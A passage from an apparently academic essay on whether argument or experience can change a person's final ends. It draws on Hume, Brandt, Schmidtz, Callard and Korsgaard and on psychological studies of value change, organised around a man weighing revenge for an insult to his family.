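Coherence alone does little to determine which ends a person should keep, as we can see by scoring it crudely. Suppose the man has five ends: revenge, his children's welfare, the neighbour's life, his uncles' trust and his father's memory. Among the ends he keeps, he scores +1 for each pair that support each other and −1 for each pair that clash. Revenge supports his uncles' trust and his father's memory, and clashes with the other two. If he keeps everything, he scores 2 − 2 = 0. If he gives up revenge, he again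 scores 0, because no supporting or clashing pairs remain. He gets the highest possible score, 2, if he keeps revenge and stops caring about his children's welfare and the neighbour's life. The obvious repair is to weight each end by how much he cares about it, but that brings back Hume's contest between passions.

According to *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a minor change in a person's situation may also radically change which set of goals is most coherent, so coherence needs some stability over time to guide anyone.

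Richardson has a partial answer. According to Garver, he rejects Henry Sidgwick's demand that practical reasoning start from a few very general axioms, because some of people's firmest judgements are concrete. The man may be surer that he must not leave these two children without a father than he is of anything general about honour. He can use that judgement to decide which end to revise. Hume would call his sureness a calm passion, and it is hard to see what could prove Hume wrong. Still, the mother can appeal to it because her son already has it.

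She might also look for a conflict within honour. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* cites Nietzsche's idea that any value eventually overcomes itself, as when a person trained in intellectual honesty begins to question the value of that honesty. The man's code forbids him to act out of fear. If he admits to himself that he is going to fight because he dreads his uncles' contempt, the code gives him a reason to stay at home. This argument needs no motive from outside the code, but it works only if he is honest about his fear.

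### Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this procedure, which he named "cognitive psychotherapy" although it is not a clinical therapy. He excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificial states such as induced relaxation, because each might bring in someone's values along with the facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test applies to things people want for their own sake. A desire that passes counts as rational only in the sense that it is not irrational to have it.

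To take Brandt's test, the man would picture, day after day, the neighbour's children at a graveside, his own cell and the likely reprisals. He would also have to picture his father's face on the day of the insult, because the test requires all the relevant facts. After a month, his wish for revenge might have disappeared or grown stronger.

Sennett asks why repetition and vividness should count as cognitive when relaxation does not. A person who has good evidence for a belief doesn't usually need to hear it fifty times. Even if repeated, vivid exposure to facts removes a desire, that does not show that desires respond rationally to information, because drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too. Drugs can also change beliefs, but plausibly by disrupting the normal process of forming them. Sennett sees no ready argument that desires are normally formed through exposure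 to facts.

Repeatedly picturing true facts can change what someone wants without giving him a reason to change. A man who pictured in detail, every evening, the bacteria that pass between two people in a kiss might stop wanting to kiss his wife, though he would have found no reason against it. Some repetition does resemble reasoning, because it helps someone take in a reason he already knew. A smoker can recite the risks for years before a vivid description may finally make him take them in. Suppose a mother has her son repeatedly picture killing their neighbour until he no longer wants to do it. She could then ask him what he had come to see. If he says that he had never thought about how the neighbour's daughter would live, and he still regards this as a reason once the images have faded, the exercise informed him. If he only feels sick whenever he thinks of a knife, it conditioned him.

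The test also has the opposite fault of counting too many desires as rational. Brandt accepted that some desires learned firmly at an early age would resist any amount of information and would therefore qualify as rational. Sennett objects that these would include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the danger and of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends. A boy who grew up on stories of his family's feuds may have acquired an equally resistant desire. Norman Daniels, whom Sennett cites, considered using stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires, but that would require another way to tell which desires are mistaken.

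Hume could accept that vivid thoughts alter passions while denying that the change corrects an error. The man also needs a motive to begin the exercise. If he expects it to weaken his concern for honour, he has the same reason to refuse it as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

### Learning what matters from experience

Millgram's *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor* describes a more familiar way of discovering that an end was a mistake. Adults get what they wanted and feel disappointed, or stumble on something unexpectedly good, and they generalise from these experiences, which Millgram calls practical induction. He entered philosophy believing that its point was to establish results others could build on, but he found that philosophers who publish a solution mostly give others material to dismantle. He also found, by doing both, that attempting solutions and dismantling other people's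 were enormously rewarding.

Millgram thinks instrumentalism would suit a migrating bird, which can rely on a desire to fly south when winter approaches. But humans keep inventing new occupations, and nobody is born with the goals a new occupation will require. A chemist who becomes the organiser of a factory floor has to learn on the job what is worth caring about there. He advises anyone considering a large pursuit to pick out the parts that might disappoint and try those first.

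An instrumentalist can redescribe all this as ordinary learning about means, saying that Millgram always wanted understanding, or enjoyment, and learned from experience where to find it. That may be true of him. It is less convincing when a friend drags someone to a choir and she finds that singing matters to her. She may already have had a general desire for whatever would turn out to be worthwhile, but she could not have worked out from that desire that she should sing. Everything definite about her new end still had to come from experience.

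The man can't try out killing his neighbour, but he can remember the wedding at which he humiliated a cousin and ask himself whether it felt as good as he had expected. He could also make the neighbour back down in a dispute over a fence and see whether the victory still matters to him a week later. If such victories give him little pleasure, he has some evidence that revenge will too. But if they delight him, he will learn by the same method to want more of them, so his mother should find out how he felt about the wedding before she brings it up.

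### Choosing an end and growing into it

Schmidtz accepts that reasoning finds means to ends, and argues that this is enough for a person to choose a final end rationally. His example is Kate, who as a teenager wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She decides on surgery, which achieves her end of settling on a career, so she no longer has to pursue that end. She goes on to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls an end like her teenage one "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by acquiring other ends.

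The argument depends on the difference between choosing an end and pursuing it. Kate chose surgery as a means of settling on something, but she need not pursue it as a means to anything. Schmidtz says that he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help his career, but he thinks he could still want to write after he retires. Kate may similarly have chosen her husband because she wanted someone to devote herself to. If her devotion were only a means to that end, she could transfer it to another man after her husband died in a car accident. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular.

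Schmidtz describes what makes an end good, though he offers no recipe for choosing one. A good end gives a person a lot to live for. It should be demanding but within the person's abilities, which is why Kate gives up hope of satisfaction from jazz guitar when her friends all find her playing intolerable. It should also leave the person able to care about other things. A chess grandmaster may think chess supremely important partly because his ability to care about anything else is withering, and if he ever tires of chess, he will have nothing left to care about.

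Hume's defenders will say that Kate found herself wanting something to live for, so her choice still rests on an unchosen desire. Schmidtz replies that even an unchosen desire can acquire a justification. People begin with an instinct to survive, and having things to live for strengthens their will to survive. Survival then becomes worth pursuing because it allows them to pursue those things. He admits that the argument doesn't work for someone with no wish to live, unless another desire, such as a desire for happiness, takes its place. He also says that he has shown final ends to be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". His account could show that the man would do well to acquire a different end, but not that honour is a mistaken one.

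That may be enough for his mother. If her son has little else in his life, the feud may be his reason for getting up in the morning. He can see, perhaps with help, that he is becoming like the chess player. Suppose he starts coaching a boys' football team because he wants something to do, and after two years he cares about the boys for their own sake. He now has an end that the feud would destroy. But the old end doesn't vanish when he chooses a new one, and the neighbour may have to live with the feud for those two years. Schmidtz also observes that people grow into their own choices more readily than into choices others make for them. If his mother enrols him as a coach without asking, he may resent it.

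### Working toward a value not yet grasped

Agnes Callard is interested in people who are less sure what they are looking for than Kate, who knew that she wanted a career. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes her definition of aspiration as a rational process by which people work to care about something new. The aspirant only partly understands the value, and tries to understand it better while learning to care about it.

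Callard develops the idea in answer to a dilemma she adapts from Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has not really changed, and if they don't, the change was not her own doing. Callard thinks the dilemma tacitly assumes that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. In her view, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. A student learning to love classical music measures her present, clumsy listening against that of the person she is trying to become, rather than measuring the music against what she already values. Her earlier desires can still cause what she does, so the later self does not have to cause anything before it exists.

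The process takes practice as well as thought. Aspirants take classes, imitate mentors, repeat exercises before they know what getting them right would mean, and sometimes pretend to enjoy things. Someone may first take an interest in good food because she happens to live in Osaka, but Callard argues that luck doesn't explain years of training her palate. Callard contrasts the aspirant with a patient, who knows that she wants a cure and can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor. The aspirant has to acquire her teacher's knowledge herself.

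Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* argues that an aspirant's reason is not internal in Williams's sense, because she can't yet fully appreciate it and because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values she already has. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, with no actual desire for it and no reason to pursue it. If the music student does feel some pull toward the music, though, Williams can count that pull among her motives, especially since he lets imagination into deliberation. If she feels none, it is hard to explain why she keeps going to concerts. Callard's best reply is that the pull alone does not contain the value the student ends up with.

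One of Callard's examples is close to the honour case. The Athenian Alcibiades is drawn to Socrates, but he thinks living like Socrates would mean losing the life of honour, the only one he knows how to lead. He would be giving up known goods for something that might not be good at all. The man whose family was insulted is in the same position with forgiveness. If he once saw a widow forgive her husband's killer, and has never been able to dismiss her as weak, that would be enough to start from. He could talk to her, or spend time with the priest he has been avoiding, and try to see what she saw. If he has only ever felt contempt for people who forgive, he has no such starting point, and his mother can't make the change for him.

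### Ends that practical reason might rule out

All these accounts must start from something the person already cares about or can be brought to feel. Kantians hope to do without this starting point. Christine Korsgaard, who has done most to revive Kant's position, begins with a principle that instrumentalists accept, that a person should take the means to his ends. The man buys a knife because he intends to take revenge. Korsgaard argues that his intention can give him a reason to buy it only if he regards revenge as worth pursuing. If revenge were merely an urge he happened to have, it would not be irrational for him to leave the shop without a knife. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) credits such arguments with much of the recent interest in the subject.

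Korsgaard then argues that what makes an end worth pursuing in the man's own eyes is that he has reflected on it and endorsed it. He must therefore value his own capacity to reflect and set ends, which Kantians call his humanity. The neighbour has the same capacity, so the man must value it in the neighbour as well. He can't do that while killing the neighbour to repair the family's name. If the argument works, it rules out revenge whatever the man wants. Other Kantians add that everyone must have certain ends. Herman (2007), in *Obligatory Ends*, defends general duties to relieve suffering, meet need and develop oneself, but admits that such duties tend to be open-ended.

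Each step has its critics. *Practical Nihilism* argues that Korsgaard's argument is incomplete if it is possible that people have no practical reasons. The man might then buy the knife without thinking that anything justified it. He might also value his capacity to choose because it is his, or his family's, and see no reason to value the neighbour's. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public. When a victim asks his tormentor how he would like the same treatment, the tormentor hears an argument and not just a noise. But a man of honour may answer that if he had insulted the neighbour's family, he would expect the neighbour to come for him, and would think less of the neighbour for not doing so. He applies his brutal rule to himself, so to change his mind a Kantian would have to show that he is wrong to accept it even in his own case.

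Even if that can be shown, the proof may not stop the man. Korsgaard holds that reasons motivate people insofar as they are rational, so if he understands the proof and still sharpens the knife, he has failed to be rational and has not refuted her. To act on the proof, he would have to care about justifying himself to the neighbour, and he may not. His code could supply the missing motive, because codes of honour often require a man to answer to his equals. His mother should then ask him whether he regards the neighbour as an equal.

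## What argument has achieved in experiments

Whether an argument can give the man with the insulted family a new end is partly a question of fact, and psychologists have studied such questions in experiments since the 1960s. They ask people how much various values matter to them, give some of them an argument, and ask again days or months later. If those who heard the argument change their answers and a control group does not, the argument has probably had an effect. It may have changed what they want for its own sake, but people also change their answers when they learn a fact that makes something look more useful, when a value has been brought to mind for a short time (made "salient"), or when they guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. A man who tells a researcher that he now cares less about honour may therefore be as dangerous as he was before.

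### Freedom for oneself, equality for others

The best-known experiments used Rokeach's survey, in which people rank eighteen terminal values, defined as desirable states of existence. Rokeach thought that people live with inconsistent values because they never notice the inconsistency. Other psychologists tried to change people's attitudes by getting them to act against those attitudes, or by telling them that someone important to them disagreed. Rokeach instead wanted to show people a conflict they already had. He expected them to change the value responsible if the conflict made them dissatisfied with themselves.

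*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure. Students at Michigan State University ranked the eighteen values for themselves and then guessed how their fellow students would rank them. The experimenter showed them a table of earlier students' rankings, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students then said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they had taken part in it. Another table showed that active supporters ranked equality slightly above freedom, while opponents put freedom near the top and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents might be "indifferent to other people's freedom". Finally, the students compared their own rankings with the table, without being told to change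 anything.

The students ranked the values again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after fifteen to seventeen months. At three weeks, equality had risen by an average of 1.91 places among those who had seen the tables and by 0.68 among controls, who had only ranked their values. At fifteen to seventeen months, the figures were 2.68 and 0.32. Attitudes to civil rights had not improved at three weeks but had by the later dates. The students also received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. Those who had seen the tables were more likely to join than controls, and McLellan reports that the difference was statistically significant.

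Salience is unlikely to explain a difference that lasted more than a year, and few people would join an organisation to please an experimenter they had met months before. The result was less clear in an earlier version of the experiment. Equality rose by between 1.5 and 1.7 places in three weeks, but it also rose by 0.79 among the controls, and chance could explain the difference.

We can also infer little about any one student from these averages, because rankings shift even without any argument. When students ranked the values twice, about three weeks apart, the two rankings of a given value had an average correlation of only 0.64. One student moving equality up two places is therefore very weak evidence that his values have changed.

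### The same argument about labour unions

If Rokeach was right about why the method worked, it should work on other topics too. A 1970 variant at the same university tested this. In it, 52 students saw the civil rights argument with "happiness" in place of "freedom", which accused them of caring about their own happiness but not other people's. Another 37 saw the same argument with "labor unions" in place of "civil rights", along with real survey figures about supporters and opponents of unions. A control group of 27 saw neither.

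Two weeks later, the civil rights group ranked equality 1.94 places higher than before, while the unions group ranked it 0.27 places lower and the controls 0.15 places lower. After six weeks, all three groups ranked it higher than at the start, by 2.29, 0.62 and 0.48 places respectively.

Psychologists usually express such results as an effect size, written d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals are spread around their average. In this variant the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.2 places after two weeks, so for the civil rights group:

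d = (1.94 − (−0.15)) / 3.2 ≈ 0.65

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average student who saw the civil rights argument raised equality more than about 74 per cent of the controls did. After six weeks d had fallen to about 0.49, equivalent to 69 per cent. Values of d from different studies are only roughly comparable, because some researchers divide by the spread of the changes, as here, and others by the spread of the scores themselves.

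The effect was close to zero in the unions group, even though these students had also read that people like them put their own happiness above equality. If noticing that conflict were enough, they should have changed as well. A plausible explanation is that a student at the time might not mind resembling an opponent of labour unions but would be ashamed to resemble an opponent of civil rights. The comparison is imperfect, because opponents of unions had ranked equality thirteenth and opponents of civil rights seventeenth, so the unions table reflected less badly on people who ranked equality low.

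In Rokeach's own results, students raised freedom even though his argument implied that they valued it too highly. The first table may explain why. It put freedom first because freedom had the best average position of any value, but in the 1970 sample that average was only about fifth. A student who ranked freedom fifth was therefore typical, but the table would have made him think he cared about it less than his classmates did. He may have moved it up to match them. This kind of conformity cannot explain the rise in equality, because the same table put equality eleventh.

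### Which part of the procedure mattered

McLellan tested the procedure with parts left out. He randomly assigned white students to five groups, and 287 of the students completed the study. One group went through the full procedure, three groups each missed one part, and the fifth served as controls. The controls also saw other students' rankings, but without any comment on particular values. Four weeks later, he compared each group's rankings with the controls' rankings.

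| What the students received | Equality, places above controls | Freedom, places above controls |
|---|---|---|
| Own rankings, other students' rankings, experimenter's interpretation | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Other students' rankings and the interpretation | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own and other students' rankings, no interpretation | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Own rankings and the interpretation | 0.28 | −0.20 |

The full procedure worked again. Leaving out the students' own rankings did not weaken the effect on freedom, but it did weaken the effect on equality, which was no longer statistically significant. There was almost no effect without the interpretation or without the figures on other students.

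The students who received no interpretation had to write their own. McLellan counted an answer as correct if it contrasted wanting freedom for oneself with wanting it for others, and 41 of the 62 students did not make this contrast. Some wrote that white people don't care about equality because they already have it. Of the 17 students who already ranked both values high, 12 drew the contrast, compared with one of the 16 who ranked both low. McLellan thinks these students were protecting themselves from an unwelcome conclusion. They may also have cared too little about either value to notice the pattern. In either case, the people the argument was meant for were the least likely to work it out alone.

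The experiment also gives some evidence that a wish to please the experimenter was not enough to produce the change. Students who received the interpretation without the figures on others heard how he thought equality and freedom should rank. They could have pleased him by putting equality at the top a month later, but they barely moved it. The wish to please may still have contributed where the figures made his view more convincing.

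Social pressure is harder to rule out. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that it could fully explain Rokeach's first results, since students at the time lived among people who favoured equality. The controls lived among the same people and changed less, which counts against this explanation. McLellan still concedes that social pressure might be necessary for a change, even if it cannot produce one alone. Nobody in these studies tried to make students care less about equality, and he doubts that anyone could have succeeded on that campus.

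Even the full procedure failed with many people. Of the students who had ranked equality tenth or lower before the procedure, nearly 41 per cent ranked it the same or lower afterwards.

Attempts to change other values had mixed results. Weddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, adapted the method to try to get black students at a southern university to rank "black value system" higher and "a world at peace" lower. McLellan recounts that their rankings differed from those of the controls immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. One would expect such a brief change from salience or a wish to please. McLellan suggests that the method failed because it was meant to make the students rank peace lower, when they cared about peace and had no reason to be ashamed of that.

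Hollen, in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, had more success with the value "a world of beauty". His students read part of a speech in which a well-known social psychologist explained why beauty deserved a higher place. They immediately ranked it higher, and those he retested a month later still did, although they were not a random sample. The speech also mentioned that young, educated people ranked beauty higher than the public did, so the students may have been responding to those people's preferences as much as to the psychologist's reasons.

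### Whether equality became an end

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, came closest to testing why Rokeach's students changed their values. He divided students who had ranked equality thirteenth or lower according to whether he thought the low ranking conflicted with their self-image. Five weeks after the procedure, equality had risen significantly only among those with the conflict. Grube concluded that the method can change a value only in a direction that protects a person's self-esteem.

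This fits Hume quite well, since an existing desire leads to the change. A student wants to be a fair person, learns that fair people rank equality high, and ranks it higher himself. It does not follow that he valued equality only as a means before the change, or that he does now. He may have acquired a new end for the sake of an old one, like Kate, who chose surgery because she wanted a career and came to love surgery. Or he may care about equality only as long as it lets him think well of himself. His ranking does not distinguish these two cases, so someone would have to ask him whether he would still want other people to be treated as equals if his good opinion of himself did not depend on it.

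The students may instead have learned a new use of a word. "Equality" on a printed list is vague, and McLellan admits that people find the ranking difficult and have little confidence in their answers. The experimenter taught the students to read "equality" as other people's freedom. A student who had always wanted other people to be free could then move the word up the list without wanting anything new. Joining the NAACP is better evidence than the ranking, because new members had done something for equality. But a student could also have joined because he had come to believe that staying at home made him selfish.

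On this evidence, a conflict between two of the man's values will probably not lead him to change either unless he also dislikes what it implies about him. Suppose his mother points out that he ranks honour above his children's safety. He may be troubled and start to reconsider if he thinks of himself first as a father, but he may take the remark as a compliment if he thinks of himself as the only one in the family brave enough to avenge it.

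### Values people have never had to defend

In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that many values are beliefs almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have never needed to collect reasons for them. They asked students to write down their reasons for valuing such things as equality and helpfulness. Merely writing these reasons led students to change their ratings of how important the values were. Students who had first received reasons to draw on did not change their ratings.

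As in the laddering interviews, a person who can't say why equality matters may never have thought about it, or may want it for its own sake. If she wants it for its own sake, it would be a mistake to decide that it matters less than she thought because she can't find a reason for it. The exercise would have shifted her rating without showing her anything wrong with the value. But if she had only been repeating a word she learned at school and had never cared much about equality, the change could be a sensible correction.

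Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, went on to test a direct attack on the value of equality. They drew on the idea of inoculation, that people who have practised answering objections should resist later ones, much as a vaccinated person resists a disease. In their first experiment, some students wrote in support of equality or refuted arguments against it, while others had no practice. All then read a message attacking equality, and those who had practised were less persuaded. In a second experiment, some students only read reasons for or against equality, others refuted objections, and some did both. Those who did both resisted most.

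Students who had prepared a defence thought of more replies to the attack, and those who thought of more replies then rated equality as more important. Salience is an unlikely explanation, because every student had equality in mind while reading the attack. They differed in how many replies they had. The result suggests that argument affects how firmly people hold even a very general value.

The experiment does not show that the students who had no practice stopped valuing equality as an end. A message might, for example, persuade readers that equal treatment makes everyone poorer. They might then rate equality lower because of this cost, while wanting it for its own sake as much as before. The students also gave their ratings soon after reading, so the ratings do not show how they would have felt later.

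The mother has a better chance of changing her son's mind if she raises the subject before he has had to defend his idea of honour, when the first serious objection may shake him. After twenty years of listening to his uncles explain why a man must answer an insult, he will have an answer to most of what she says. Poor arguments may even make matters worse, because each one he refutes gives him practice, so she would do better to prepare one good conversation than to nag him every evening.

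### Half an hour on helping others

More recent experiments mostly use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten broad kinds, such as benevolence, or concern for the welfare of the people one is close to. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 experiments, reported in 14 articles, in which researchers tried to change how important such values are to people. They concluded that deliberate change is possible but difficult, because people usually regard their own values as good and so don't want to change them.

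Russo and colleagues distinguish a value's importance from its salience, or how readily it comes to mind. A song can bring pleasure to mind in someone who doesn't care much about pleasure. In one experiment, participants rearranged scrambled sentences containing words about the environment, which brought a value to mind without giving any reason for it. If a researcher asks about values right after such a task, people may well rate the one they have just been thinking about higher than they normally would.

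Most of the 25 experiments can't rule this out. Seven measured values only after the task, so they had no earlier rating for comparison. Only one experiment measured values again after four weeks, and one other did so after three months. More than half tried to raise concern for others, a popular value and so an obvious one to report to an experimenter. The review also left out unpublished work, which is more likely to include failed attempts.

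In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv describe an experiment in which students spent 30 minutes on exercises about the importance of helping people. The exercises had students persuade themselves instead of listening to someone else, appealed to their wish to be consistent, and used reminders that bring a value to mind. Control students did similar exercises on how far personality can change. Benevolence rose with an effect size of 0.53, which was still 0.43 after four weeks. In one of the paper's experiments, students who had done the exercises were also more willing to volunteer.

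An effect that keeps about four-fifths of its size for a month is more than a passing reminder. But the three experiments had only 142 students in total, or about 24 in each group. In a plain comparison of two groups of that size, chance alone can shift d by more than 0.5 in either direction, so the four-week figure is rough. The exercises also mixed reasons with reminders, so nobody can say how much the reasons contributed. And they asked students to care more about something most of them already liked, whereas the man's mother wants him to care less about something he is proud of, so a similar half-hour might well have no effect on him.

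### Values that do not fit together

Some philosophers think people revise their ends to make them more coherent. If so, people whose values are least coherent should change them the most. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in children and adolescents in *Value incoherence precedes value change*. They combined 13 samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 participants who were aged 6 to 18 at the start and reported their values two to six times.

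The researchers measured coherence using Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, someone who cares a great deal about helping friends will usually care less about having power over people. The researchers calculated how well each child's answers fitted both this pattern and the one typical of the child's own sample. Children whose values fitted poorly at the start had values that changed more later on. This link was stronger for the sample's pattern than for the theoretical one, and it did not depend on age.

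The finding is consistent with the idea that incoherence prompts people to reconsider, but the researchers only observed the children and gave them no arguments. A child whose values are out of line with those of other children may change to fit in. Some children may also have answered carelessly. A nine-year-old who ticks boxes at random will look incoherent at the first measurement and seem to have changed by the second. More than two measurements help to separate a steady trend from such noise, but not every sample had them.

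This kind of coherence also differs from the kind philosophers discuss. The man who values honour, loyalty and tradition, and cares little about the welfare of strangers, could fit Schwartz's circle very well. By this measure he would be unlikely to change, even though he may lose the children he loves because of his feud.

### What people buy and give

All these ratings are weak evidence because people can say something matters without acting on it, so Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at what students ate. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they divided 1,332 students on large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it in class for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a related video.

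The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among those who took the class on meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards, a drop of about one eighth. Among those who discussed charity, it stayed at 52 per cent. After the class on meat, 43 per cent of the students who took it agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who discussed charity.

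The students were choosing real meals at their own expense, and they had much less reason to please a researcher than people filling in a questionnaire, although classmates in the queue may have influenced them. This makes the study one of the best demonstrations that a class built around an argument can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the students acquired a new end. Most of them presumably disliked animal suffering already. If the class taught them how farms treat animals and convinced them that their lunch contributed to it, then it changed their purchases by changing their beliefs, as Hume would allow. One could test this by telling them about a farm where the animals live well. Students who were willing to buy its meat would have been avoiding meat as a means of avoiding cruelty. Any who still refused might have come to object to killing animals for food, however well the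 animals had lived.

The three researchers repeated the work with 730 students, who all read the article on meat and discussed it. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. This did not differ between those who saw the film and those who didn't, so the film does not seem to account for the change of opinion, though it may have had some extra influence on purchases. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases among students in the class, and stayed constant among students who had not taken it. But the researchers had receipts from only 113 students in the class and had not assigned the comparison group at random, so this result supports the earlier one but is weaker.

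Persuading people to give to charity was harder at first. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues gave people philosophical arguments for donating and then let them give away part of a possible bonus. The arguments raised donations no more than an unrelated passage did. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would work, and the five finalists all raised donations above those of a control group. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer described children who slowly go blind from an eye infection called trachoma, and told readers that as little as $25 could prevent the blindness. They then asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight.

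Argument can affect giving, even though the early attempts failed. A clinician or a judge should therefore be slow to call someone unreachable because one set of reasons has failed. Still, the donors chose within minutes of reading, so the children were fresh in their minds. They had also learned a striking fact about what a small sum can do. Both the timing and the fact could have influenced the donors without changing their terminal values, since nearly everyone already minds when a child goes blind. The man's mother could try the same approach by telling him what would become of the neighbour's daughter without her father. Its success will depend on whether he already cares at all what happens to the girl.

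## Changing values without argument

Most changes in people's values probably happen without anyone trying to persuade them. Bardi and Goodwin (2011) take this view in *The Dual Route to Value Change* because people tend to resist arguments against values that are central to how they see themselves. The man whose family was insulted can prepare his answers when he expects another speech about forgiveness from his mother. He has less reason to resist a new job or neighbourhood, because neither looks like an attempt to change him. A drug or an electrode in the brain might change what he wants without his thinking about honour at all.

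### Two routes and five triggers

Bardi and Goodwin treat a value as a mental framework for interpreting events. A value usually stays the same because people remember events that fit it and reinterpret those that don't, but something in their surroundings can change it in two ways.

On the automatic route, a cue brings a different value to mind without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a collectivist country to an individualist one. Her flatmate, speaking the local language, invites her to a spa. She associates that language with pleasing oneself, so she thinks of the pleasure rather than the cost. On the effortful route, the person notices a challenge to a value and thinks it over. They may then decide that the value matters less than they had thought, or refuse to consider the question further.

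Either kind of change normally fades, because a person's old values keep shaping how she sees things. It lasts if similar cues or challenges keep coming, as they do for an immigrant who hears the new language every day. Occasionally a single challenge can produce a lasting change, for example when a long discussion leads someone to connect a value with many parts of her life.

One of five things that can set off a change is priming, in which a cue brings a value to mind. Chinese people fluent in English who answered a questionnaire in English gave more weight to individualistic values than others who answered it in Chinese. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) pooled many experiments and found that priming also had a moderate effect on what people did, but someone can act on a reminder without coming to want anything new.

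Adapting to new circumstances can also trigger a change in values. People tend to give up values they cannot pursue and adopt those their surroundings reward. In one study that Bardi and Goodwin cite, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later. Security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more. If the man moved to a city where nobody knew his family, he would have few chances to defend its honour and might slowly lose interest in it. But if honour makes him feel safe, living among strangers could make it matter more to him.

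People also take on the values of groups they identify with, as new employees did after spending time with mentors. They may change a value to stay consistent, either because someone has pointed out a conflict, as Rokeach did with his students, or because they notice how they have been behaving. A man who has to greet his neighbour politely every morning may come to think of himself as someone who can let things go. The last trigger is direct persuasion, which Bardi and Goodwin expect to work best on values a person has no strong opinion about, or already holds and could hold more firmly.

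Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, so their model, like Rokeach's survey, does not distinguish a new end from a new means.

### War, work and the passing of time

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured people's values before and after an event, an attempt to change those values, or just a period of time. They sorted the values into Schwartz's four broad groups and expressed each change as Hedges' g, a version of the effect size d that corrects for small samples. The table gives the statistically significant results, with the number of samples in brackets.

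| | Concern for others | Security, tradition and conformity | Power, achievement and pleasure | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0.51 (6) | – | 0.50 (3) | – |
| Passage of time | 0.37 (8) | 0.46 (7) | 0.28 (7) | 0.36 (6) |
| Education | 0.31 (11) | 0.32 (9) | 0.29 (11) | 0.23 (10) |
| Regional economic change | 0.20 (2) | 0.79 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.23 (2) |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 (4) | 0.20 (3) | 0.21 (3) |
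| War and terrorism | – | 0.94 (3) | – | – |

Interventions (any controlled attempt to raise or lower a value) moved concern for others by 0.51, while the passage of time alone moved it by 0.37. The difference of 0.14 has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so chance could easily explain it. But interventions are often short, and values have less time to drift in an afternoon than over several years.

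War and terrorism had the largest effect, moving security, tradition and conformity by 0.94. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.16, the square root of the variance Pop and David print (0.026). They list the standard error as 5.847, which would make the estimate worthless, and they blame small samples and mixed age groups. But 5.847 is the Z value, the effect divided by its standard error (0.936 / 0.16 ≈ 5.85), printed in the wrong column. The estimate is therefore much more precise than they report, but it comes from only three samples, which included both children and adults.

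Openness to change lies opposite security and tradition on Schwartz's circle, so one should fall as the other rises, but the figures for time are positive for both. Pop and David looked for an effect in either direction, so some of their figures may show how far people's ratings moved but not which way. If so, ordinary fluctuations in people's answers would also make the effects look larger. The direction of the war result is easier to believe, because other researchers found that security became more important to Finnish students after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

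An earlier review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), found more stability in adults' values. It covers 25 samples of adults who reported their values at least twice. Those who initially cared more about a value than other people did usually still did so later, even after potentially life-changing events. The small changes that did occur seldom matched what theories predicted.

The two reviews can both be right. If a war makes everyone in a town care more about security, the average rises while the most cautious people remain the most cautious. Pop and David also included studies of children and studies that compared different groups at different dates. The man's mother should probably not expect him to grow out of his concern for honour. If he cares about it more than anyone else in the district at thirty, at forty he will probably still be among those who care most, even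 if the whole district has become more peaceful.

After a war, people may value security much more without any change in their ends. A family that has spent a winter in a cellar has learned how easily it could lose everything else it cares about, and may rate security higher for that reason. If the family loses interest in security once it feels safe again, it probably wanted security as a means of protecting those other things.

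### Conditioning

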